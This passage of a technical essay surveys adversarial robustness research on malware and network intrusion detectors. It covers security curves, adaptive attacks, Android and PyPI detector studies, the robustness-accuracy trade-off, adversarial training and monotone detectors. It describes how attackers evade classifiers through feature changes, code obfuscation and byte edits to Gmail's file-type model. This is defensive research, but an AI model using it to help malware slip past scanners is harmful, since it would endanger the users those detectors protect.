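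The remaining condition is the *budget*, the amount of change the test allows. For an Android app, it may be the number of features the attacker can add or remove. For network flows, researchers often cap the shift in each feature and write the cap as ε.

### Security curves

A *security curve* plots a detector's performance against the attacker's budget. Biggio and Roli show the curves of two hypothetical classifiers crossing. The classifier that is more accurate without an attack deteriorates faster and ends up below the other. The curves for A and B would also cross, with A falling from 95% to 38% and B from 85% to 76.5%. *Adversarial robustness evaluation of hybrid CNN-LSTM-transformer NIDS on evolving threats* (González-Ramos, Abril and colleagues, 2026) calls for security curves to become a standard measure for network intrusion detectors.

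Biggio and Roli warn against measuring robustness by the smallest change that fools a model, a practice taken from image recognition. An attacker who can make 50 changes has no reason to stop once a sample barely evades detection, and will lower the detector's score as far as those 50 changes allow. The curve should therefore show the result of the best attack at each budget. It can never rise as the budget grows, because every change possible under a small budget is also possible under a larger one. If a published curve does rise, the attack was too weak at that point.

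Carlini and colleagues define two common measures of robustness, and both can be read from this curve for a detector. One is the worst-case loss at a fixed budget, which corresponds to the curve's height at that budget. The other is the average size of the smallest change that evades detection. When the budget counts whole changes, this average is the sum of the curve's heights at 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two detectors can have the same average but perform differently at a given budget. If every attack needs exactly 10 changes to evade one detector, while half need 1 change and half need 19 to evade another, the average is 10 for both. With a budget of 5, the first detector still catches every attack and the second catches half.

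### Why a failed attack proves little

Testing every member of *M*(*z*) is usually impossible, so researchers run an attack program that searches for a version the detector misses. If the program finds one, the detector does not robustly detect *z*. Such a version may still exist if the program finds none, so the measured robust detection rate is an upper bound on the true rate. For some detectors, researchers can instead prove mathematically that no admissible change evades detection.

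The bound can be very loose. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, and Šrndić and Laskov suggested that the model's complicated, nonlinear decision rule was hard to reverse. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was designed for linear models and was too simple for this one. With co-workers, they then developed an attack that followed the slope of the nonlinear model's score, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable.

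A more recent case is PAD-SMA, a defence for Android malware detectors. In earlier tests with 15 attacks, the attack success rate against it was below 16.55%, even with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, raised that rate to 94.56%. Their success rate was 36.34% with fewer than 10 changed features and 89.79% with 50.

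The earlier attacks were poorly suited to binary features. Each feature is 0 or 1, depending on whether an app contains something, but the attacks produced fractions and rounded them crudely. Improving the rounding alone raised one existing attack's success rate against PAD-SMA from 8.25% to 36.82%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also criticise earlier tests for running attacks briefly and with the same settings against every defence. In their own experiments, two existing attacks reached success rates of about 80%, so much of the apparent robustness had probably come from careless testing. Their new attacks changed feature vectors and assumed full knowledge of the defence, so the 94.56% figure does not measure how many working apps would evade detection.

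They also tested four defences that add a second model to look for signs of tampering. An *oblivious* attacker doesn't know about the second model and often triggers it, while an *adaptive* attacker takes both models into account. Under adaptive attacks, the defences missed more than 90% of the malware with fewer than 10 changes, and all of it with 20. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against oblivious attackers to be of very limited use. A defence that fails such a test is certainly weak, but passing is almost no evidence that it is robust.

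*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines thirteen published defences. Testing each one properly meant searching its paper and source code for possible weaknesses, then developing an attack to exploit them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running several attacks and counting the defence as beaten on an input if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector on 30% of inputs. If they succeed on entirely different inputs, an attacker who can try both gets 60% through, but reporting only the best single attack gives a success rate of 30%.

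*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by modifying the defence so that it is certain to have a weakness, then running the original attack on the modified version. If the attack cannot find that weakness, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

### A forest that collapsed

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares a random forest with two neural networks on 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices. The models sorted flows into twelve classes, one benign and eleven malicious. The table gives their accuracy on unaltered flows and after two attacks. FGSM shifts every feature once, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and PGD refines the shift over 40 steps.

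| Accuracy | Random forest | LSTM | "CNN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.98% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 26.8% | 85.0% | 95.5% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 26.9% | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 26.6% | 49.0% | 45.3% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.0% | 29.6% | 28.7% |

The forest lost about 73 points under the smallest change tested, while the network that Raj and colleagues call a convolutional neural network (CNN) kept 95.48%. They conclude that accuracy and robustness are inversely related and recommend CNNs for networks under attack.

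The 95.48% figure comes from the weaker of the two attacks. PGD reduced the CNN to 85.4% at the same budget, so 85.4% is the better figure for its robustness. Although it is called a CNN, the network has six fully connected layers and no convolutional layers, which would scan neighbouring inputs for local patterns. Its results are therefore not evidence in favour of convolution.

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient, the slope of the model's error as each feature changes. A forest has none, because its trees compare features with fixed values and its output changes in jumps. Raj and colleagues therefore computed the changes on the CNN and gave the altered flows to the forest. The forest's collapse is more striking because, unlike the networks, it faced an attack designed for a different model. For the same reason, the test did not measure the forest's worst case. The forest's accuracy even rises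 from 26.6% to 28.0% as the PGD budget doubles, which suggests that a stronger attack was possible.

The altered flows could hardly exist on a real network. The 30 features include a flow identifier, both port numbers, the protocol and the time of recording, all converted to numbers, and the attacks could shift each one independently. A protocol code might end up between the values for TCP and UDP. Raj and colleagues first describe the changes as modest ones that an attacker could plausibly make, but concede among the limitations that the attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". This may matter most for the random forest. If a tree splits flows just above a value that many of them share, such as zero, a tiny shift can move all of them to the wrong side, even if no real flow could take the new value. Zaro's random forest still caught over 90% of known attacks when only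 features under the attacker's control could change. The two experiments used different traffic, but the contrast is a good reason not to reject random forests because of Raj and colleagues' results alone.

The accuracy in the table also differs from a robust detection rate, because it counts a port scan mistaken for another kind of scan as an error, although the detector would still raise an alarm. The attacks also altered benign flows, which an intruder trying to hide has no reason to do. For the forest, accuracy may even overstate how well it detected attacks. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, and a model that called everything benign would match the forest's accuracy and very nearly its F1 score. If the forest did this, its detection rate fell to almost zero. This is only an inference, since Raj and colleagues do not say so and describe the forest as failing on benign traffic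 too.

Three models are far too few to establish an inverse relation. At ε = 0.01 the ranking by robustness is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, but with three models this would happen by chance one time in six. At the two larger budgets, the more accurate network, the LSTM, also did better than the CNN under PGD. The models differ in type as well, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of being a forest rather than a network. A proper test would need many models of each type, with a range of accuracies.

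### The Android competition

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, which Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised for a security conference in 2025, avoided several of these problems. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, who won the main track, describe the rules and their winning system in *DeepTrust* (2025). Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector qualified only if its false-positive rate was at most 1%.

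The first track measured detection with 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes to an app's features, and the result at 100 decided the winner. The attack was a search program that tried combinations of changes and kept those that lowered the detector's score. It had access to the detector's scores and the list of features it used, but not to the model's internals. In a separate problem-space track, the program changed the app files themselves, using only changes that had been applied without corrupting the app.

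The table shows the false-positive rate (FPR), the detection rate at each budget, and the detection rate after up to 100 changes to real files.

| Detector | FPR | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100, real files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7%* |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
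| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| XGBoost* | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Random forest* | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% | – |
| SAdvNet* | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% | – |

\* Tested by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues outside the competition.

DREBIN detected 77.3% of unaltered malware and none after 100 changes. This is the detector that had partly learned to recognise app stores in the experiment by Arp and colleagues. SecSVM is a similar linear model that spreads its weight more evenly over the features, so any single change has little effect. Among the detectors within the false-positive limit, DeepTrust had the highest detection rate both with and without an attack. This does not fit the inverse relation that Raj and colleagues proposed.

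Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust beat the next-best entrant, SecSVM, by 266% at 100 changes, catching 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps to SecSVM's 68. DeepTrust's attack success rate was still about 75%, meaning that three quarters of the malware it had originally detected evaded it. Part of its lead may come from the false-positive rule, which capped the rates but did not make them equal. DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms on the benign apps, nearly the whole allowance, while SecSVM raised 22. SecSVM would probably have caught more malware with a lower threshold.

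DeepTrust combines two neural networks, both trained on simulated attacks. It flags an app if the first network, SAdvNet, classifies it as malicious with very high confidence, or if the second network classifies it as malicious. Otherwise, an anomaly detector determines which network's classification is used. SAdvNet alone exceeds the false-positive limit. It outperforms DeepTrust when attackers make 25 changes to an app but does worse at 50 and 100, so their security curves cross.

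Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's robustness to the differences between its networks. The attacker sees one score without knowing which network produced it, and a change that helps against one network may not help against the other. The evidence for this explanation is less clear than they suggest. In one experiment, adding a second network raised detection at 25 changes from 31.4% to 40.1%, but the false-positive rate also rose from 1.1% to 1.7%. In another, detection at 25 changes fell slightly.

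This explanation also casts doubt on the 19.9%. If the design works by confusing a search that follows the score, an attacker who knew the design could target both networks together. The competition ran the same search program against every entrant without adapting it to DeepTrust, so the figure against such an attacker may be much lower.

The attack on real files barely affected DeepTrust, which still caught 77.7% of the malware. The attacker had to keep each app intact, which ruled out many changes, and was not allowed to know the detector's features. The other detectors ranked differently than they had in the feature-space attack. C-PCT, a neural network designed for training in stages on successive batches of data, caught almost nothing after 100 feature changes, but it caught three times as much malware as SecSVM when the changes had to work in real files. A buyer who chose between those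 two on the feature-space results would have picked the worse one for this more realistic attack.

A third track measured how well detectors performed as apps changed between 2020 and 2022, with no attacker altering the test files. Although DREBIN was the easiest entrant to evade in the other two tracks, it won this one, narrowly ahead of DeepTrust.

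## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

DeepTrust beat the other entrants in the Android competition both with and without feature changes. Its robustness may still have had a price, because the same system built without defences might have caught more unaltered malware. Many researchers suspect that there is always such a price, and their argument has three premises:

1. Some features help to separate malicious inputs from benign ones, but attackers can change them cheaply.
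2. A robust detector cannot rely on those features.
3. A detector that doesn't rely on them has less information, so it makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

### Testing the premises on a malicious package

Criminals upload malicious packages to PyPI, the public repository where Python programmers share code. Such a package might contact the attacker's server after installation, and the server's address might appear in the code as readable text. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for malicious PyPI packages. Its features include the number of web addresses in the code and the number of calls to security-sensitive functions.

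The first premise is true of the address, because it helps the detector but the attacker can disguise it without changing what the package does. Rewriting code this way is called *obfuscation*. When Montaruli and colleagues obfuscated malicious packages automatically, their best model's detection rate fell from 95% to 24%.

The second premise is too strong. A detector can count a suspicious address as evidence of malware without counting its absence as evidence that a package is harmless. It then still catches attackers who leave the address readable, and attackers who hide it only remove that one piece of evidence. Monotone detectors apply a similar idea to every feature. Disguising the address can also leave traces, since encoded text looks more random than ordinary text and the detector also measures randomness. But harmless packages sometimes contain encoded text, so this trace is probably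 weaker evidence than the address itself.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the detector's other features. If the package has to call a function that runs the attacker's commands, and the detector already detects that call, the address may add little. Some features are useful only within one dataset, like the app-store address that helped DREBIN. Any attacker can copy that address into an app, so leaving it out would lower a detector's score on that dataset but might not make the detector less effective in use.

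The argument therefore works only if a changeable feature carries information that the harder-to-change features lack.

### A theorem about one reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data with this property. Each input has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, *x*₁, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. The input also has *n* weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

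With *p* = 0.95, *n* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only *x*₁ is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when *y* is +1. This shift is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in each weak feature, but it makes the classifier that relied on the average almost always wrong. The attacker cannot change the sign of *x*₁, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only *x*₁ is still right 95% of the time.

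The theorem covers every possible classifier on this data. Let *robust accuracy* be the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly after the worst change the attacker can make. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − *d*, then

robust accuracy ≤ *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. For a classifier that is 96% accurate, the limit rises to 76%.

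Counting 10,000 inputs confirms the 19%. In 500 of them, *x*₁ is misleading and the weak features point to the correct label. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes 100 mistakes, so even if all of them fall on these 500 inputs, it follows *x*₁ in only a fifth of such conflicts.

The attacker then shifts the weak features so that they look like those of the other class. In 9,500 inputs, *x*₁ is correct but conflicts with the weak features. These inputs look exactly like unaltered ones from the other class with a misleading *x*₁, so the classifier again follows *x*₁ a fifth of the time and gets 1,900 right. In the other 500, every feature points to the wrong label, and the classifier gets them all wrong. Its accuracy under attack is 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%. A classifier that made some of its 100 mistakes on inputs where *x*₁ is correct would do worse.

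More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

In the theorem, the attacker can alter both classes, but malware authors alter only malware. The same counting then limits the robust detection rate to at most *F* × *p* / (1 − *p*), where *F* is the false-positive rate and is no more than 1 − *p*. Altered malware with a correct *x*₁ looks like the 5% of benign files with a misleading *x*₁. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can flag at most a fifth of those benign files, so it catches at most a fifth of the altered malware that resembles them, and the limit is again 19%.

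In this version, robustness need not reduce detection of unaltered malware. A detector that raises an alarm if either *x*₁ or the average of the weak features indicates malware catches nearly all unaltered malware and 95% of altered malware, but it also flags about 5% of benign files. On the network with 1,000,000 events a day, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day. Comparing detection rates alone would not show the increase in false alarms that comes with robustness here.

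In a rough malware equivalent, *x*₁ could record whether a program encrypts the user's documents, which ransomware and a few backup tools do. The weak features would be thousands of small statistics about the file's bytes and text. However, a malware author can rarely shift thousands of statistics at once, each in the most damaging direction, because changes to a real file have side effects. The theorem proves that the conflict can exist, but real detectors may face a much milder form of it.

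### The reply from separated classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in the image data commonly used to study it. They call data *r-separated* if any two examples with different labels are at least 2*r* apart, and prove that such data always allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size *r*.

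The proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class. It is also more than *r* from every other class, because the original input was at least 2*r* from them, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The classes in the data of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because *x*₁ sometimes indicates the wrong class and the normal distributions of the weak features overlap.

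Yang and colleagues then measured the distance between images from different categories in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the closest two such training images were 0.212 apart, on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The usual attack on this dataset changes each pixel by at most 0.031. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images in two of the datasets, the separation in all four was larger than their usual attacks require.

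Trained networks still fell far short of what the proof allows. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training had 93.8% accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The most robust network in the main comparison reached 48.6% robust accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was 84.5%. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, because the robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. On photographs of house numbers, this raised one method's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. A network trained with dropout but without regard to robustness was still more accurate, at 96.7%.

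The nearest-class classifier also requires complete knowledge of each class, while a real model learns from a limited sample. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that, for classifiers that add up weighted features, robust learning on some well-separated data needs more examples as the number of features grows, while ordinary learning does not. Android detectors often use 10,000 features, so a shortage of data could make robustness hard to achieve even if the classes are well separated.

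### Why working malware stays malware

Yang and colleagues studied images, and malware has no good counterpart to the distance between pixels. But malicious and benign files are still separated if the attacker can make only admissible changes. These changes leave the attack working, so every version of a malicious file that the attacker can produce is also malicious. A detector that always labelled files by what they do would therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, however large the changes.

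Nobody knows how to build this detector, but the fact that it could exist matters for the argument. It means that any conflict must come from how real detectors work:

- **Features.** The extractor may give altered malware and a benign program the same vector.
- **Data.** The training set may contain too few examples to show which signs of malware survive an attacker's changes.
- **Models.** The features and data may be good enough, but the model may be unable to represent the right rule.

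The one exception is software that can be legitimate or malicious depending on who installed it and why. For example, an IT department and an intruder may install the same remote-control program. A detector that sees only the file cannot classify both cases correctly, whether or not anyone is trying to evade it. It would also need information about the surrounding system.

### Adversarial training

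*Adversarial training*, which means training a detector on inputs altered by simulated attacks, is the usual way to make a learned detector more robust. Most measurements of the cost of robustness come from it. Formally, it looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over *x′* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*θ(*x′*), *y*) ].

Here *x* is a training example with label *y*, Δ(*x*) is the set of changed versions allowed, *f*θ is the model, and the loss *L* measures how wrong its output is. The maximum is the attacker's best change, and the minimum is the defender's best response. In practice, training alternates between the two:

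1. The program takes a batch of labelled examples.
2. In the inner search, it looks for the allowed change to each malicious example that increases the model's loss the most.
3. It keeps the label "malicious" on the altered version, because the attack still works.
4. In the outer update, it adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered versions, and usually on the originals as well.
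5. It repeats the search, because the updated model has different weak points.

Suppose a malicious package scores 0.93 and the inner search finds a version that scores 0.40. The update might raise that version's score to 0.85. The next search might find another version that scores 0.55, which becomes the next training example.

The inner search can follow the gradient of a neural network, but with decision trees it has to test changes by their effect on the score. Either search may miss the worst change, in which case the model learns to resist only the changes the search found. Searching also adds a good deal of computation to every update.

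On the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has an accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely only on the feature *x*₁, and both accuracies become 95%.

Their results on real images depended on how large a change the training allowed. On handwritten digits, training against small changes raised robust accuracy from 29.5% to 95.1%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 99.3%. Training against changes three times as large lowered ordinary accuracy to 97.4%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6% with the smallest changes tested and to 79.6% with changes four times as large. Adversarial training also improved ordinary accuracy on the digits when there were few training examples, the effect that Sanderson and colleagues describe.

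### The file-type model in Gmail's malware scanner

Gmail first checks attachments against signatures and then identifies each file's type, so that a PDF goes to a scanner that specialises in PDFs. Magika, an open-source neural network from Google, is one of the models that identify file types. It doesn't detect malware itself, but malware is more likely to get through if Magika sends it to the wrong scanner.

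Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that an attacker who knew Magika's internals could make it misidentify 90% of test files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, without damaging the format. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF past its whole scanning pipeline, but only after further changes to get around checks that did not involve Magika.

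Nasr and colleagues then tried adversarial training with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 altered bytes. Without it, the model identified 99% of unaltered files correctly. Training with 10 altered bytes reduced that to 97%, and training with 15 reduced it to below 90%. When attackers changed more bytes than the training had covered, almost every attack still succeeded. They describe this as a fundamental trade-off and did not pursue the method further.

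The evidence does not show that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is fundamental. The inner search attacked the public version of Magika rather than the model being trained, so it did not target the new model's own weaknesses. Standard adversarial training might have reduced accuracy by more or less. The evaluation set contained ten files of each of 113 types, although real attachments are mostly of a few common types. The figures also measure how well the model identifies file types, not how much malware Gmail would have missed.

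The defence that Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it. Even an attacker with a great deal of computing power had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. One round of scrambling had little effect on ordinary accuracy, but further rounds lowered it considerably. This defence reduces accuracy less because it assumes a weaker attacker, who develops attacks on the public model. Someone with access to the private model and its key could still succeed.

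### Seven Android detectors

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared how much accuracy seven Android malware detectors, including linear models and neural networks, lost when hardened. REPLICANT is an attack program that learns by trial and error which pieces of code from benign apps to add to malware. The dataset contained 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. McFadden and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021 or 2022, hardened it over 15 rounds of adversarial training and tested it on later apps, repeating the whole process ten times with different random choices.

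The table shows F1, a combination of precision and detection rate, before and after hardening with REPLICANT. The first pair of columns covers the first month after training, and the second pair averages F1 over three years. The last column gives the attack success rate after hardening, for either REPLICANT or an older attack called APG, whichever was higher. Both attacks had full access to the detectors.

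| Detector | First month, before | First month, after | Three years, before | Three years, after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 10.1% |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 32.2 | 9.3% |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 3.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 17.2% |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 16.0% |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 51.2% |
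| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 8.8% |
| Mean | 80.4 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 16.6% |

Hardened detectors lost an average of 5.6 points in the first month, but the losses varied widely. SecSVM lost 17.9 points, the random forest lost 1.5, and DeepDrebin, a neural network, lost none. The random forest was also harder to evade than SecSVM after hardening. All seven detectors used the same features, apps and training attack, so much of the loss must come from the type of model. The two linear models were among the three that lost most. This makes sense because a linear model gives each feature one weight, and must reduce that weight for every app to make the feature less useful to attackers. A forest or neural network can rely on a feature in some combinations and ignore it in others.

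Hardening with APG instead lowered F1 by an average of only 3.1 points, but REPLICANT then evaded the detectors 62.4% of the time. The random forest most clearly shows the risk of testing with APG alone. Its F1 after hardening was 84.0, slightly better than before, and APG succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time, which would suggest that robustness did not reduce accuracy. But REPLICANT evaded the same forest 77.4% of the time. DeepDrebin is a more convincing example of robustness without lost accuracy. After hardening with APG, its F1 rose from 79.4 to 81.3, and neither attack succeeded more than 13.6% of the time.

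Over three years, average F1 was higher with hardening, and four of the seven detectors improved. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered apps act as new malware variants and help the detectors recognise later malware. But unhardened detectors miss a large share of newer malware, so hardening could also raise F1 as the training data age simply by making detectors raise more alarms. The F1 scores were not compared at a fixed false-positive rate, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The scores are also very low with or without hardening, and a detector in use would need regular updates, which create further problems for robustness.

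McFadden and colleagues also tested whether hardening protects against changes not included in training. They hardened the detectors using only half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT evaded these detectors 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use the full set. The detectors therefore lost first-month accuracy in exchange for protection against a particular list of changes, which attackers can extend.

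### Malicious packages on PyPI

On Montaruli and colleagues' benchmark of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages, adversarial training made their XGBoost model more robust to the obfuscation tested without reducing its accuracy on unaltered packages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model caught 95.3% of unaltered malicious packages and 24.3% of obfuscated ones before this training, and 95.6% and 86.8% after it. The second set of obfuscated packages was created to defeat the retrained model, so the improvement did not come just from memorising the old ones. However, the attack used the same kinds of obfuscation as the training, and McFadden and colleagues' results suggest that new kinds could reduce detection much more.

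The next test used 122,398 package releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, of which 354 were malicious. The model caught 242 of the malicious releases (68.4%) when its training set included none of the obfuscated packages, 246 (69.5%) when it included 20% of them, and 146 (41.2%) when it included all of them. Each version also raised about 1,200 false alarms.

The result at the 20% share looks better than it should, because Montaruli and colleagues chose that share after comparing results on these same releases. At the eight other shares between 10% and 90%, the model caught between 220 and 239 malicious releases, slightly fewer than without adversarial training. A typical choice would have lowered the detection rate by a few percentage points.

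The drop in detection from 62.1% to 41.2% when they added the last tenth of the obfuscated packages may have more to do with which packages these were than with how many. They had started with the packages that the original model scored as most likely to be malicious, so the last tenth were those it scored as least likely. Training a model to flag packages that closely resemble harmless ones also raises the scores of harmless packages. The threshold then has to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, and ordinary malware can fall below it. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the case the theorem describes, in which altered malware and benign files have the same features.

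The model trained with the 20% share detected 65 obfuscated malicious releases, compared with 59 for the original model, but it detected two fewer malicious releases that were not obfuscated. Most malicious releases on PyPI contained none of these forms of obfuscation, so this defence had limited value at the time. It would matter more if attackers obfuscated more of their releases.

A later set of 91,949 releases provides a fairer comparison, because it was not used to choose the share. With the original training data, adversarial training raised detection from 68.1% to 70.8%. When both models also trained on the earlier PyPI releases, it raised detection from 77.3% to 83.3%. False alarms fell very slightly in both cases. This is the best evidence here that a detector can become more robust without losing accuracy in real use, although it covers only 37 days and 216 malicious releases.

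### Network traffic

The evidence for network detectors is weaker. In *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, an old public dataset of network connections. Its accuracy was 99.61% on unaltered data and fell to 8.85% under the strongest attacks. Adversarial training made the network harder to fool, though large enough changes to the data still defeated it. The training also slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic, which Debicha and colleagues attribute to a shift in the boundary between normal and attack traffic.

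Thompson and Suomalainen (2025), in *GAOR*, report a similar loss of accuracy for random forests and XGBoost on two newer datasets, one of them from a 5G network. They add that choosing features to suit the network can reduce this loss. If so, part of the loss comes from the choice of features, and a team could avoid that part without giving up robustness.

Debicha and colleagues altered feature vectors directly, without checking whether real traffic could produce them. This can exaggerate both the power of the attack and the accuracy lost by training against it. A model trained to resist impossible flows has to meet extra constraints, and may misjudge real traffic as a result. A fair measurement for network detectors would limit the search for adversarial examples during training to features an attacker can control, as Zaro's attacks did, and compare detection rates before and after that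 training at the same false-positive rate.

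## Detectors that are robust by construction

Adversarial training protects a detector only against the kinds of changes in its simulated attacks. Some detectors instead have a structure that makes a whole class of evasion impossible, so their robustness to that class can be proved without searching for attacks. The simplest are *monotone detectors*, whose scores never fall when an attacker adds content to an input.

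### Why additions cannot evade a monotone detector

Let *S* be the features that the extractor finds in a malicious file, and *A* any features that the attacker adds. A detector with score *f* is monotone if *f*(*S* ∪ *A*) ≥ *f*(*S*) for every *S* and *A*. With a threshold *t*, the proof takes two lines:

1. The detector flags the original file, so *f*(*S*) > *t*.
2. Therefore *f*(*S* ∪ *A*) ≥ *f*(*S*) > *t*, and the detector flags the altered file too.

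The proof assumes no limit on how much the attacker adds or what the attacker knows, so it holds even against white-box attacks.

Suppose a detector flags any program that scores above 0. A malicious program contains one piece of evidence worth +3, and each benign feature counts for −0.5. If the detector adds everything up, six added benign features bring the score down to 0 and the program evades detection. If the detector uses only the strongest malicious evidence as its score, the score stays at 3 no matter how many benign features are added.

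The second detector wrongly flags more harmless software. A backup tool may encrypt documents just as ransomware does, which is worth +3, but also have ten ordinary features such as a help file and a settings window. The summing detector gives it 3 − 5 = −2 and lets it through, while the second detector gives it 3 and raises a false alarm. No monotone detector can avoid this kind of error completely. If a harmless program has every feature of some piece of malware and a few more, its score is at least as high as the malware's, so a detector that catches the malware must also flag the harmless program.

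### Sufficient and, in a weak sense, necessary

The two-line proof assumes that adding content to a file can only add features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Their conditions concern a list *M* of transformations available to the attacker. The feature mapping φ must be monotone, meaning that no transformation in *M* lowers any feature. The classifier must also be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score. These two conditions are sufficient for robustness to any sequence of transformations from *M*.

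Many common features fail the first condition. A byte histogram records each byte value's share of a file, and an attacker can lower one share by adding text made of other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues tested the effect on Windows malware with eight automated black-box attacks. An ordinary model built from many decision trees used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes such histograms. After all eight attacks, it still caught 75.0% of 200 originally detected files. A monotone version caught 73.5%, so the constraint gave no protection.

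They then used 40 features, chosen because attackers would find them hard to lower. The monotone trees now caught 100% of the attacked files and the ordinary trees 99.0%. Accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), was 76.2% for the monotone trees and 92.3% for the ordinary ones. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. The constraint therefore lowered AUC by 16 points and raised measured robustness by one point. It also provided a proof of robustness, which matters because each attack ran for only 60 seconds per file, and a stronger one might evade the ordinary trees far more often. Gimenez and colleagues still judged that an unconstrained random forest, with an AUC of 94.6% and 98.5% robustness, offered the best compromise.

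They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be written as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. For example, if an attacker can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the first function falls but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so a monotone classifier can safely use the sum.

This converse establishes necessity only in a weak sense, because a robust detector need not be monotone in its original features and the theorem gives no practical way to find the right transformation. In the extreme case, the transformed feature can be the detector's own verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, since no change in *M* can turn a robust detector's 1 into a 0. The published proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, although the definition only requires it not to fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a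 drop from 0.95 to 0.85 satisfies the definition but violates the proof's assumption. Using the verdict in place of the score repairs the proof.

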